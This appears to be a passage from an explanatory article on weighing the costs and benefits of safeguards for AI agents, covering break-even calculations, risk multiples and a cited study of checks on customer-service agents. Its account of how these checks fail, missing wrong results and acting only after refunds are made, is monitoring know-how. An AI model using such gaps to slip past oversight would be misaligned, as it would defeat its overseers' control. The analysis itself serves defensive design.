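The main objection is that a large enough imagined loss can justify any safeguard. If the possible loss is $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the candidate safeguard breaks even at one disaster in about 45,000 years. The same argument would support each additional safeguard without showing which of them work. Assuming a larger loss also doesn't improve a poor catch rate.

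Money spent guarding against one danger can't be spent on others. Stewart and Mueller's 2008 report lists US regulations by their cost per life saved, in 1995 dollars. Seat belts and air bags cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a 1987 limit on workers' exposure to formaldehyde cost about $103 billion. A safeguard can also cause a disaster, for example by blocking the command that would have stopped an outage. A team that applies a safety margin to the harm a safeguard prevents should also apply one to the harm it might cause.

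Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, treat a measure as tolerable unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk, a compromise that allows some caution but still sets a limit. They also cite their earlier work, in which a very risk-averse decision-maker would have only a 48% chance of preferring to keep the air marshals if the probability of an attack were 1% a year. This suggests that even strong caution does not clearly justify a measure with little benefit for its cost.

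The software team could adopt such a test by choosing a multiple before it sees the results. With a multiple of three, it would accept costs of up to three times the expected benefit. But it would then also approve the candidate at a conditional catch rate of 5%, where the candidate costs 2.2 times as much as it saves. The team should therefore reserve the multiple for losses the company could not survive, and use plain expected value for its usual $50,000 losses. For catastrophic losses, it should also favor controls that limit damage however the attack is worded, such as backups the agent cannot reach.

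### Other uses of the money

If V is positive, the candidate is better than doing nothing, but the team could also spend the money on something else. Suppose narrowing its agents' permissions would cost $80,000 a year, including the work the agents could no longer do, and would reduce the average loss from $50,000 to $20,000. The team also has an old filter that stops one harmful action a year that nothing else would catch. The filter costs $70,000 to run and blocks 10,000 harmless actions a year, at a cost of $5 each.

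| Change | Loss prevented | Added cost | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Install the candidate | $300,000 | $110,000 | $190,000 |
| Narrow permissions | $600,000 | $80,000 | $520,000 |
| Remove the old filter | −$50,000 | −$120,000 | $70,000 |
| Install the candidate after narrowing permissions | $120,000 | $110,000 | $10,000 |

Narrowing permissions is the best single change, and it removes almost all of the candidate's value because each remaining miss does less damage. A team that evaluated each change separately against the current system and added the results would expect $710,000 but get $530,000. The team should instead choose the best change, recalculate V for the others, and repeat until no remaining change is worth its cost.

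The estimated value of a safeguard can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested software that helps AI customer service agents plan their work and checks the results before accepting them. In the simulated shop tasks that they classed as high-risk, a final check alone reduced the share of runs that ended with a wrong result accepted by 48.4 percentage points. The full package of planning and checking reduced it by 49.8 points, 1.4 more than the final check alone, but added 12 times as much to the running cost.

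Compared with no added software, the full package paid for itself if each wrongly accepted result cost more than about $0.90, using the average value Zhang and colleagues assigned to a completed task. Compared with the final check alone, the break-even point was about $70, based on their averages. The $70 figure is uncertain because the two options had different numbers of matched runs and the 1.4-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

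Across all the shop tasks, the check rejected 83 of 137 wrong results but also 16 of 92 correct ones, and Zhang and colleagues did not estimate the harm from those 16 rejections. The check also ran after the agent had finished, so rejecting a result did not reverse a refund or cancellation the agent had already made. If most of the damage comes from such actions, a check before they take effect could be worth more than one that rejects a larger share of wrong results afterward.
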